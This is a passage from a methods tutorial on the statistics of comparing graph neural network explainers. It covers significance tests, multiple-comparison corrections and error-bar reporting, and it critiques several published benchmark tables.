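The sign-flip test still assumes more than equal means. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compares language models across training seeds, either the two scores in a pair must be interchangeable, or the differences must be independent and symmetric around zero.

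Rare failures break this symmetry. Suppose A beats B by 0.03 on 90% of networks and loses by 0.27 on the other 10%, so the true mean gap is zero. An experiment with ten networks has a 35% chance of containing only wins for A, in which case the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.002. The paired t-test would be just as misleading. If an explainer is known to fail on some networks, the experiment needs enough networks to include several failures.

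### Correcting for many comparisons

If 25 comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, a table with no real differences will contain 1.25 significant results on average. The chance of at least one is 72% if the comparisons are independent.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive in a group of comparisons at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one less than that number, and so on. It stops at the first result above 0.05. With four p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two become 0.008 and 0.036 and stay significant. The third becomes 0.060 and is no longer significant, although it would have been if tested alone.

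The number of comparisons affects how many networks a benchmark needs. With ten networks, the smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.00195, which stays below 0.05 after Holm's correction for up to 25 comparisons (0.049) but not for 26. Comparing all ten pairs of five explainers on ten datasets takes 100 comparisons and needs at least 12 networks. If the only planned claim is that one new explainer beats four older ones, 40 comparisons are enough.

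Researchers also have to decide which comparisons to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's correction separately within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests. In the largest group, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00033 to be significant. Separate groups make sense for separate questions, but if the seven groups are independent and each is tested at 5%, the chance of a false positive in at least one is still about 30%. Researchers should fix the groups in advance so that they can't put a favourable result in a small group.

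da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, provide software that makes this kind of analysis the default for graph neural networks. It compares the accuracy of the networks themselves, not of explainers, but the same tests apply. They trained four architectures with ten seeds on three citation datasets, which gives six comparisons per dataset. They used the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences by their ranks and has the same smallest p-value as the sign-flip test. After Holm's correction, both tests found the same ten of 18 comparisons significant.

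Some of these gaps were small. GCN beat GraphSAGE on the Cora dataset by 0.012 in accuracy, with a corrected Wilcoxon p-value of 0.012. With five seeds, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 0.375.

Significant results can also favor different models on different datasets. GCN beat the Graph Transformer by 0.017 on Cora and lost to it by 0.017 on CiteSeer, and both differences remained significant after the correction. Averaging the two would give a gap of zero and hide both differences.

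Da Costa and Modenesi ranked four architectures on each of ten varied tasks and averaged the ranks. The averages ran from 2.10 to 2.90, so no two architectures differed by the 1.48 needed for statistical significance. This shows no consistent winner across tasks, but comparisons within single datasets showed real differences, so their conclusion that the well-known differences between architectures disappear is too strong. An explainer benchmark should also test each dataset separately before declaring an overall winner.

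### Twenty-five comparisons in one table

Chen and colleagues tested five explainers on five datasets, with and without their own method, STORE, which explains a retrained copy of the network. Each of the 25 comparisons used ten GCNs, and the mean AUC was higher with STORE in 23 of them.

They report each score as a mean ± a second number that they don't define, so anyone reanalyzing the scores must first work out what it is. Ten AUCs between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.527, and so a standard error of at most 0.167. One of the undefined numbers in the table is 0.326, which is too large to be a standard error. It could be half the width of a 95% interval only if nearly all ten AUCs were close to 0 or 1, so it is almost certainly a standard deviation.

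The table shows three of the comparisons, all for PGExplainer. A paired t-test would reach the 5% level if the correlation between the scores with and without STORE were higher than the value in the last column.

| Dataset | Without STORE | With STORE | Unpaired 95% interval for the gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.672 ± 0.326 | 0.758 ± 0.232 | −0.18 to 0.35 | 0.96 |
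| Mutagenicity | 0.533 ± 0.272 | 0.774 ± 0.189 | 0.02 to 0.46 | about 0 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.784 ± 0.031 | 0.802 ± 0.020 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 0.59 |

Chen and colleagues report a relative gain of 12.8% on BA-2motifs, but the data are also compatible with a much larger gain or a substantial loss.

In unpaired tests, about two of the 25 comparisons are significant at the 5% level: PGExplainer on Mutagenicity and GNNExplainer on Alkane-Carbonyl, each with a p-value of about 0.035. That is close to the 1.25 expected by chance. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 25, so neither comparison remains significant.

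The appendix repeats the experiment with GIN. STORE again had the higher mean in 23 of 25 comparisons, and two differences were again significant at the 5% level in unpaired tests. Both were on BA-2motifs and Benzene, with p-values of about 0.04, for ReFine, an explainer that learns edge scores for each class and then adjusts them for each graph. The two differences that were significant with GCN were not significant with GIN.

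The consistent direction of the 25 comparisons is better evidence for STORE than any single comparison. If the comparisons were independent and each had an even chance of going either way, 23 or more would go in the same direction about twice in 100,000 tries. They aren't independent, though, because the five explainers ran on the same networks for each dataset. One lucky set of networks could favour STORE in all five comparisons on a dataset. How much this changes the probability can't be estimated from the published means.

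Paired tests on the scores for each seed could settle many of the comparisons, provided that both versions of each explainer started from the same ten networks. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, even the gain of 0.018 would be significant if the two versions' scores had a correlation above 0.59 across seeds. Pairing could help less on BA-2motifs. The two standard deviations there differ by 0.094, so the standard deviation of the paired differences must be at least 0.094. A paired t-test therefore could not give a p-value below about 0.018, which would not be significant after correction for 25 comparisons.

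The same caution applies when comparing variants of one method. STORE draws edge weights from two normal distributions, one for edges that the explainer marks as important and one for the rest. Chen and colleagues compared this with using uniform distributions and with drawing weights without regard to importance. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the AUC was 0.802 with normal distributions, 0.795 with uniform distributions and 0.763 without importance, with standard deviations between 0.020 and 0.035. The difference between the normal distributions and the weights drawn without importance is significant in an unpaired test (p ≈ 0.01), so using importance seems to help. The gap of 0.007 between normal and uniform distributions is well below the standard deviations and could be due to chance.

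Even if the gain were significant, it would still be unclear what STORE improved. STORE explains the copy, whose predictions matched the original network's for 93.5% of the BA-2motifs test graphs but only 80.3% of the Mutagenicity ones. The training gives higher weights to edges that the explainer has already selected, so the copy may rely on the motif more than the original does. The AUC would then rise without the explanation becoming more faithful to the original network. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation, but only if the task has a unique explanation and both networks are close to the best possible accuracy. The second condition is doubtful for Mutagenicity, where the accuracy is 0.77.

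### A large gap can be less certain than a smaller one

One comparison in the same experiment needs no per-seed data. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, PGExplainer had an AUC of 0.784 ± 0.031 and GNNExplainer had 0.640 ± 0.018. The gap is 0.144, with an unpaired 95% interval of 0.120 to 0.168. The p-value is below one in a million, so the difference would remain significant after correction for any number of comparisons a paper could reasonably include.

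On BA-2motifs, the gap between the same two explainers is slightly larger, at 0.157, but its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.40. PGExplainer's spread between networks is ten times as large there. Comparing only the means would make this result look stronger than the earlier one, even though its interval includes zero.

### Two standard deviations as a rule for ties

Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, propose treating any difference below two standard deviations as a tie. They explain a network that flags suspicious connections in a changing graph. One of their scores measures how well the explainer finds the time step that mattered. It divides the effect of removing the chosen step by the effect of removing a random one, so a score of 1 is chance level.

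Adding a term to an explainer's training objective raised its score from 1.081 to 1.601 over three seeds. The gain was reported as 0.519 ± 0.226 and was counted as real because it is 2.29 times the error bar.

A t-test gives a weaker result. If 0.226 is the standard deviation of the three paired differences, the standard error is 0.130 and the p-value is 0.058. If 0.226 is already a standard error, the p-value is 0.15. The gain misses the 5% level either way, and a sign-flip test with three seeds couldn't reach it. The new term may well help, but three runs don't establish that. All three runs also seem to use the same trained detector, so they don't show what would happen with another.

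The rule fails because it uses a fixed number of standard deviations regardless of the number of runs. This table gives the smallest gap that is significant in a paired t-test, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences.

| Runs | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 |

The rule is slightly too lenient with three runs and much too strict with ten. Under the rule, explainers A and B would tie because A's advantage is 1.7 standard deviations of the differences, even though A beat B on every network and the p-value is about 0.0005.

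The standard deviation itself is also very uncertain with three runs. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* recommends reading such a value only as an order of magnitude. If the differences are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.226 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation from 0.12 to 1.4.

Nekka and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently either. They say that optimising a separate mask for each prediction keeps an advantage in fidelity, with a combined score of 0.383 against 0.286 for their method. Their method's score has a standard deviation of 0.078 and the other's is close to zero, so the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations and should count as a tie under their rule. The rule is still better than comparing bare means, and they are right that single-seed tables can report differences smaller than the noise. But a paired interval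 also shows whether a difference exceeds the noise, and it takes the number of runs into account.

### Resampling seeds or resampling graphs

Two studies from 2026 use careful statistics but support different claims, because they treat different things as independent repetitions.

In their study of what it means to remove an edge, Di Mauro and colleagues treated the training seed as the unit of analysis. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they averaged the results over up to 50 graphs per network and then over the four network depths to get one number for each of the ten seeds. They computed intervals by resampling those ten numbers and p-values with the exact sign-flip test.

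The main quantity measured how much one ranking's advantage over another depends on the definition of removal. Its sign was the same for all ten seeds in ten of the 11 combinations. Di Mauro and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and allows for dependence between the tests. The correction raised the p-values from 0.002 to 0.005.

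For BA-2motifs with GCN, the remaining combination, the average was −0.26, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.06. The estimates ranged from 0.43 for two-layer networks to −0.92 for four-layer networks, so the average describes neither well. The lack of significance therefore doesn't mean that the definition of removal has no effect.

Di Mauro and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX on equal numbers of edges, a comparison they treat as exploratory. On Mutagenicity with GCN, removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the prediction more often than removing SubgraphX's, by 7.2 percentage points (interval 5.2 to 9.5), but the interval for the difference in logit drop included zero. Retraining the networks would probably not reverse the first result, but comparing the explainers by logit drop instead would leave no clear winner.

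The other study, *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026), used the graph as the unit of analysis. Its explainer looks for edges in molecules that are sufficient for the prediction, edges whose removal changes it, and edges whose removal leaves it unchanged. Sarvmaili trained networks with three seeds for each of ten divisions of the data and explained every test molecule with the three networks that had not seen it in training. The analysis averaged the paired differences over those three networks, then resampled molecules and applied Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

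On Mutagenicity, removing the edges that MPGE selected lowered the predicted probability by 0.024 more than removing those that GNNExplainer selected. The interval for this difference is 0.022 to 0.026, and the corrected p-value is about 10⁻⁶⁸. MPGE selected fewer edges on average (16% against 21%), so its larger effect doesn't come from removing more edges.

The tiny p-value comes from treating the 4,337 molecules as independent, although about 430 molecules share each set of three networks. Sarvmaili acknowledges this dependence and says that the results describe the evaluated molecules and don't guarantee the same outcome with new training samples. The results support the claim that MPGE beat GNNExplainer on average for these networks. The experiment includes 30 trained networks for this dataset, so averaging the differences within each network would allow a rough test of whether MPGE's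 advantage would hold with new training samples.

A comparison can also be unfair even when the p-value is small. MPGE did worse than CF² by 0.275 on the same score, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But CF²'s explanations kept 58% of the edges, almost four times as many as MPGE's, and removing a larger explanation usually changes the prediction more.

Pairing can also leave out most of the data if an explainer often returns nothing. In 64% of its attempts on Mutagenicity, MPGE found a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer did so in 2%. Sarvmaili could therefore compare the sizes of those sets on only the 239 molecules where both explainers had succeeded at least once. On BBBP, a dataset about whether molecules enter the brain, only one molecule met that condition. In such cases, comparing success rates over all molecules is more informative.

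Training seeds aren't always fully independent either. In Di Mauro and colleagues' experiment, each seed also set a new split of the same dataset, so any two networks shared many training graphs. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for this situation. For $J$ seeds whose differences have standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ between seeds, the variance of the mean difference becomes

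$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar d)=s^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

Researchers commonly set $\rho/(1-\rho)$ to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. If A and B's networks had each used a new split, with 80% of the graphs for training and 10% for testing, the extra term would be 0.125. The interval for their gap would widen from 0.014–0.034 to 0.009–0.039, and the p-value would rise to 0.006. The extra term doesn't shrink as seeds are added, so even 1,000 new splits of one dataset leave some uncertainty. A synthetic benchmark can avoid this problem by generating new graphs for every network.

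### The smallest gap that matters

With enough networks, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would matter to a user, and compare the whole interval with that margin. The table uses a margin of 0.05 in AUC. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
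|---|---|---|
| A over B (invented, paired) | 0.014 to 0.034 | A is better, but by too little to matter |
| PGExplainer over GNNExplainer, Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.120 to 0.168 | PGExplainer is better by a useful amount |
| STORE with PGExplainer, Fluoride-Carbonyl | −0.007 to 0.043 | any gain is too small to matter |
| STORE with PGExplainer, Mutagenicity | 0.02 to 0.46 | probably a gain, of unknown size |
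| STORE with PGExplainer, BA-2motifs | −0.18 to 0.35 | undecided |

Neither of the last two STORE results without a significant gain proves that the difference is zero, but they lead to different decisions. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the interval rules out any gain large enough to matter. The BA-2motifs interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing, and only more networks or paired scores would narrow it.

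A margin in AUC is hard to choose because AUC has no direct meaning for someone reading an explanation. A BA-2motifs graph with a house has six motif edges and 20 others, which makes 120 pairs of one motif edge and one other edge. A gap of 0.024 means that about three more pairs are in the right order, possibly all far down the list. Precision is easier to judge, since one more correct edge in a list of six raises it by 0.17.

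The margin also depends on the user's alternatives. If B runs ten times faster than A, few people would give up that speed for a gain of 0.024. Both explainers fail on networks 4 and 8. Without those two networks, A's mean would be about 0.07 higher, so finding out why the explainers fail there could be worth almost three times as much as switching from B to A.

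## Reporting the results and reading a published table

A results table reduces thousands of explanations to a few numbers, which readers can judge only if they know how the researchers obtained them. A complete report on explainers A and B fits into one table, its caption and a file of scores.

### What to report

NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist after authors asked for more guidance on responsible research. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without the checklist before review. The table compares the whole checklist, which includes an item on error bars, with what an explainer benchmark should report. Some details for A and B are new, and both these details and the scores are invented.

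| What to report | Entry for A and B | In the NeurIPS checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of networks, explainer runs per network and instances | 10, 2 and 100 | no |
| What varied and what stayed fixed | model and explainer seeds varied; graphs, split and settings stayed fixed | yes |
| Meaning of ± | standard deviation over the ten network scores | yes |
| Interval method and assumptions | t-interval over networks; mean roughly normal | yes |
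| Scoring rule | AUC for each house graph, with both directions of an edge merged, then averaged | only under general test details |
| Target-network accuracy | 0.99 on average, 0.97 at worst | no |
| Failed and excluded runs | 12 networks trained, two rejected for accuracy below 0.95 | only the computing time they took |
| Random baseline | AUC of 0.503 | no |
| Paired difference | 0.024 (0.014 to 0.034) | only as one possible significance test |
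| Score for every seed | a file with 4,000 rows | only under general advice on sharing data and code |

The checklist gives "initialization" as an example of what an error bar might capture. In an explainer benchmark this word is ambiguous, because the target network and the explainer can both start from random values. Researchers who run PGExplainer ten times on one network could truthfully report error bars over random initialization. A caption should therefore say whether the model seed, the explainer seed or both varied between runs.

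The error-bar item also omits the number of runs, which readers need to convert a standard deviation into a standard error. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes an item for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

NeurIPS prefers that authors report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim 96% confidence if they haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed. This avoids an unverified claim, but two standard errors on either side of the mean can be too narrow when there are few networks. Even with normal errors, such a bar contains the true mean in about 92% of experiments with ten networks and 82% with three.

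Authors may also answer "No" to the error-bar question if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required. That reason is rarely convincing for small synthetic graphs. Amara and colleagues fine-tuned a network on BA-2motifs in 24 seconds, so training ten networks should be feasible for most groups.

Recht (2025) criticizes these requirements in *Standard error of what now*, calling the growth of the error-bar question in 2023 and 2024 "statistics creep". But Recht agrees that it is useful to check whether a randomized method gives stable or wildly variable results. PGExplainer's results on BA-2motifs are clearly wildly variable, with a standard deviation of 0.326.

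### A model table for explainers A and B

The caption could read: "The table shows AUC on 100 house graphs from one fixed copy of BA-2motifs, modified so that average degree does not reveal the class. We trained 12 GCNs with different model seeds and kept the ten with a test accuracy of at least 0.95. We ran each explainer twice on each network. The ± values are standard deviations over the ten network scores, and the intervals are t-intervals over networks."

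| | Mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.862 ± 0.148 | 0.756 to 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.55 |
| Explainer B | 0.838 ± 0.158 | 0.725 to 0.951 | 0.910 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.503 ± 0.010 | 0.496 to 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.49 |
| A minus B, same network | 0.024 ± 0.014 | 0.014 to 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Two sentences are enough for the result:

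> Explainer A had a higher AUC than explainer B on all ten GCNs, which were trained from different seeds. The mean difference was 0.024 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.034; exact sign-flip test, p = 0.002), smaller than the 0.05 margin we set in advance. Both explainers scored below 0.65 on the same two networks.

The last row of the table supports the first sentence, and the column of lowest scores alerts readers to the failures.

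### The same scores reported badly

All the numbers below come from the same ten networks.

| Way of reporting | Explainer A | Explainer B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network only | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Best network for each explainer | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Best network for A, mean for B | 0.96 | 0.838 | 0.122 |
| Highest mean in bold | **0.862** | 0.838 | 0.024 |
| Standard error after an unexplained ± | 0.862 ± 0.047 | 0.838 ± 0.050 | 0.024 |

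A single run can't show how much the explainers' scores vary between networks. With only the first network, both explainers would appear to work well, but with only the fourth, they would score 0.55 and 0.51 and both would look useless. The gap between the two explainers is similar in both cases, but a reader who sees only one network can't know that.

**The best seed** gives a score that users can't expect to get, because choosing it requires the ground-truth explanation, which nobody has for real data. The best score also tends to rise with the number of seeds, so a method run with 50 seeds has an advantage over one run with five. The comparison is even less fair if only the new method is reported by its best seed. A's best score exceeds B's mean by 0.122, five times the difference between their means.

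Putting the highest mean in bold marks the right explainer here, A. But A would also be in bold if the gap were 0.0001, or if the two explainers had failed on different networks, where a paired test finds no reliable difference. Bold type should mark only differences that pass a stated test.

**Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation** makes the explainers seem far more reliable than they are. If 0.047 were A's standard deviation, nearly all networks would score between about 0.77 and 0.96, but two of the ten scored 0.55 and 0.62. Anyone who used 0.047 as the standard deviation when planning a new experiment would train about a tenth of the networks they need.

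### When only the new method has a spread

In the results table that Luo and colleagues published for PGExplainer, only PGExplainer's scores have a standard deviation. Readers can't test the comparison with GNNExplainer from this table, because GNNExplainer's scores also vary between runs and the table doesn't report how much.

A reader can still calculate how large the unreported standard deviation would have to be to make a gap insignificant. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer leads by 0.032. If GNNExplainer's score came from a single run, that gap would no longer be significant once GNNExplainer's standard deviation between runs exceeded about 0.016. On BA-2motifs, where the gap is 0.184, the limit is about 0.094, so the result would remain significant with much more variation between runs.

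The missing spread matters less for the gradient baselines, because their spread is zero on a fixed network. The Gradient baseline had an AUC of 0.773 on BA-2motifs, 0.153 below PGExplainer's mean, which has a standard error of only 0.007, so PGExplainer clearly beat Gradient on that network. A claim about retrained networks would need the spread across them, which no row reports, including PGExplainer's.

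The table also lists a relative improvement for each dataset. On five datasets, Luo and colleagues calculated it against the best baseline. On BA-2motifs they used GNNExplainer, at 0.742, although Gradient had scored higher. The resulting 24.7% appears in the paper's abstract as the improvement over the "leading baseline". Against Gradient, the improvement is 19.8%.

Percentages are a poor way to compare AUCs because a useless explainer already scores 0.5. If one first subtracts 0.5 from both scores, the same gap becomes an improvement of 56%. The absolute gap is 0.153 either way.

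### When the noise comes from a separate experiment

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* compares a new search method with SubgraphX at four limits on explanation size, from 6 to 12 edges. The main curves show single runs, but the paper is unusually open about noise for work on explainers. To estimate the noise, the researchers reran the new method with three explainer seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset. They warn that the resulting spreads are not error bars for the main curves and, with so few seeds, give only an order of magnitude.

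The number of seeds is unclear, however, because the appendix text gives it as three and the table captions give it as five. The difference affects how precisely the standard deviation is estimated. If a standard deviation of 0.015 comes from three seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.008 to 0.094. With five seeds, it runs from 0.009 to 0.043.

The main text and appendix also report different spreads for the new method, which has two versions that measure the similarity of graphs differently. For explanations of up to 12 edges on MUTAG, the two versions' fidelity spreads are 0.003 and 0.017 in the main text but 0.015 and 0.014 in the appendix. The researchers used the main-text spreads to argue that giving the method a library of known motifs made no detectable difference to fidelity. This conclusion still holds, because the differences were 0.0016 and 0.0076,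 each smaller than that version's spread in both the main text and the appendix.

The comparison with SubgraphX is harder to check. The researchers count a gap as real if it exceeds

$$3\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+\sigma_{\text{SubgraphX}}^2}$$

but the appendix gives spreads only for the new method. For six-edge explanations on MUTAG, they report thresholds of 0.041 and 0.032 for the two versions, whose own spreads are 0.006 and 0.005. Solving the formula for SubgraphX's spread gives 0.012 in the first case and 0.009 in the second. The two values should be equal, because SubgraphX produces the same explanations in both comparisons, and rounding is too small to account for the difference. The published spreads and thresholds probably come from different sets of runs.

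The number of seeds affects this rule too. If the noise in the main curves matches the estimates, a gap of exactly three combined standard deviations has a p-value of about 0.04 with three seeds per method and 0.017 with five. The paper makes 32 such fidelity comparisons (four datasets, four size limits and two versions), so with three seeds, about one would be a false positive on average if there were no real differences.

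Some gaps are large enough to be convincing despite these limitations. For 12-edge explanations on BA-2motifs, SubgraphX's fidelity was about 0.6, while the new method averaged at least 0.955 on the 20 graphs. Even if SubgraphX's unreported spread were 0.1, the gap would exceed the threshold. However, this result, like the paper's others, describes only a single fixed network.

Another table compares GNNExplainer and PGExplainer without reporting any spreads. On MUTAG, PGExplainer's fidelity is 0.016 higher than GNNExplainer's with six edges, equal with eight, and 0.007 lower with ten. These results are not enough to rank the two explainers.

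### When a ± measures something else

The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* point out that papers don't always make clear whether an error bar shows variation between conditions or uncertainty from a limited test set. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains both good and bad reporting in the same table. Its method produces one written rule for each class instead of explaining individual predictions. The table marks every baseline that ran out of memory, produced no rule or couldn't be applied. The caption defines these marks but doesn't define the ± or give the number of runs.

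Their results also show why a table needs a trivial baseline. On one dataset, the baseline GNNInterpreter has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. If half of the nodes belong to the class, a rule that accepts every node gets the same scores. GNNInterpreter still looks better by F1 than another baseline, GCNeuron, which scores 0.45. A row for the rule that accepts every node would have shown that GNNInterpreter's scores match it.

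Sarvmaili defines the ± in the results for MPGE as the standard deviation over pairs of a graph and a network, so it mostly reflects differences between molecules and can't serve as a seed-level error bar. On MUTAG, the explanations that preserve the prediction kept 0.105 ± 0.131 of the edges. One standard deviation below the mean is a negative share, which is impossible. NeurIPS advises against symmetric error bars of this kind, and a median with quartiles would be clearer.

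In other respects, Sarvmaili's report is a good example to follow. It lists the model and explainer seeds, gives the networks' accuracy before any explanation results, and counts failed searches as failures instead of dropping them. It also states that one dataset's results exclude two of the ten test groups because their runs were unfinished, regardless of their scores.

Preserving the prediction is weak evidence that an explainer found the right edges. In Sarvmaili's results, MPGE found a set of edges that preserved the prediction in 100% of cases, but this was guaranteed because the search could always fall back on the full graph. In a smaller control test, Sarvmaili deleted every edge and kept only the node features. The network still made the same prediction, with at least 80% of its original confidence, in 49% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset.

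### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can try to answer the following questions from the table and its caption.

| Question | What to conclude if there is no answer |
|---|---|
| How many target networks did the researchers train? | The result may hold for only one network. |
| Does the ± describe networks, explainer runs or graphs? | It can't be used to test a claim about retrained networks. |
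| Is it a standard deviation or a standard error, and from how many runs? | A confidence interval can't be calculated. |
| Does every random method have a spread? | Only gaps too large for any plausible missing spread are convincing. |
| Are there paired differences or scores for each seed? | An unpaired test is the only option, and a non-significant result leaves the question open. |
| Did all explainers run on the same networks and graphs, with the same scoring rule? | The gap may come from the setup. |
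| How accurate were the target networks? | A low score may be the network's fault. |
| How many runs failed, and what happened to them? | The mean may be too high. |
| What would random or constant output score? | An AUC can be compared with 0.5, but other scores may be no better than chance. |

A missing answer limits what a result supports, but doesn't prove the result wrong. Often the authors can supply the answer without running anything new. If they trained ten networks, they can publish the scores for each seed, and readers can calculate the spread, the paired differences and the number of failures. If they trained only one, they have to train more or restrict their claim to that network.
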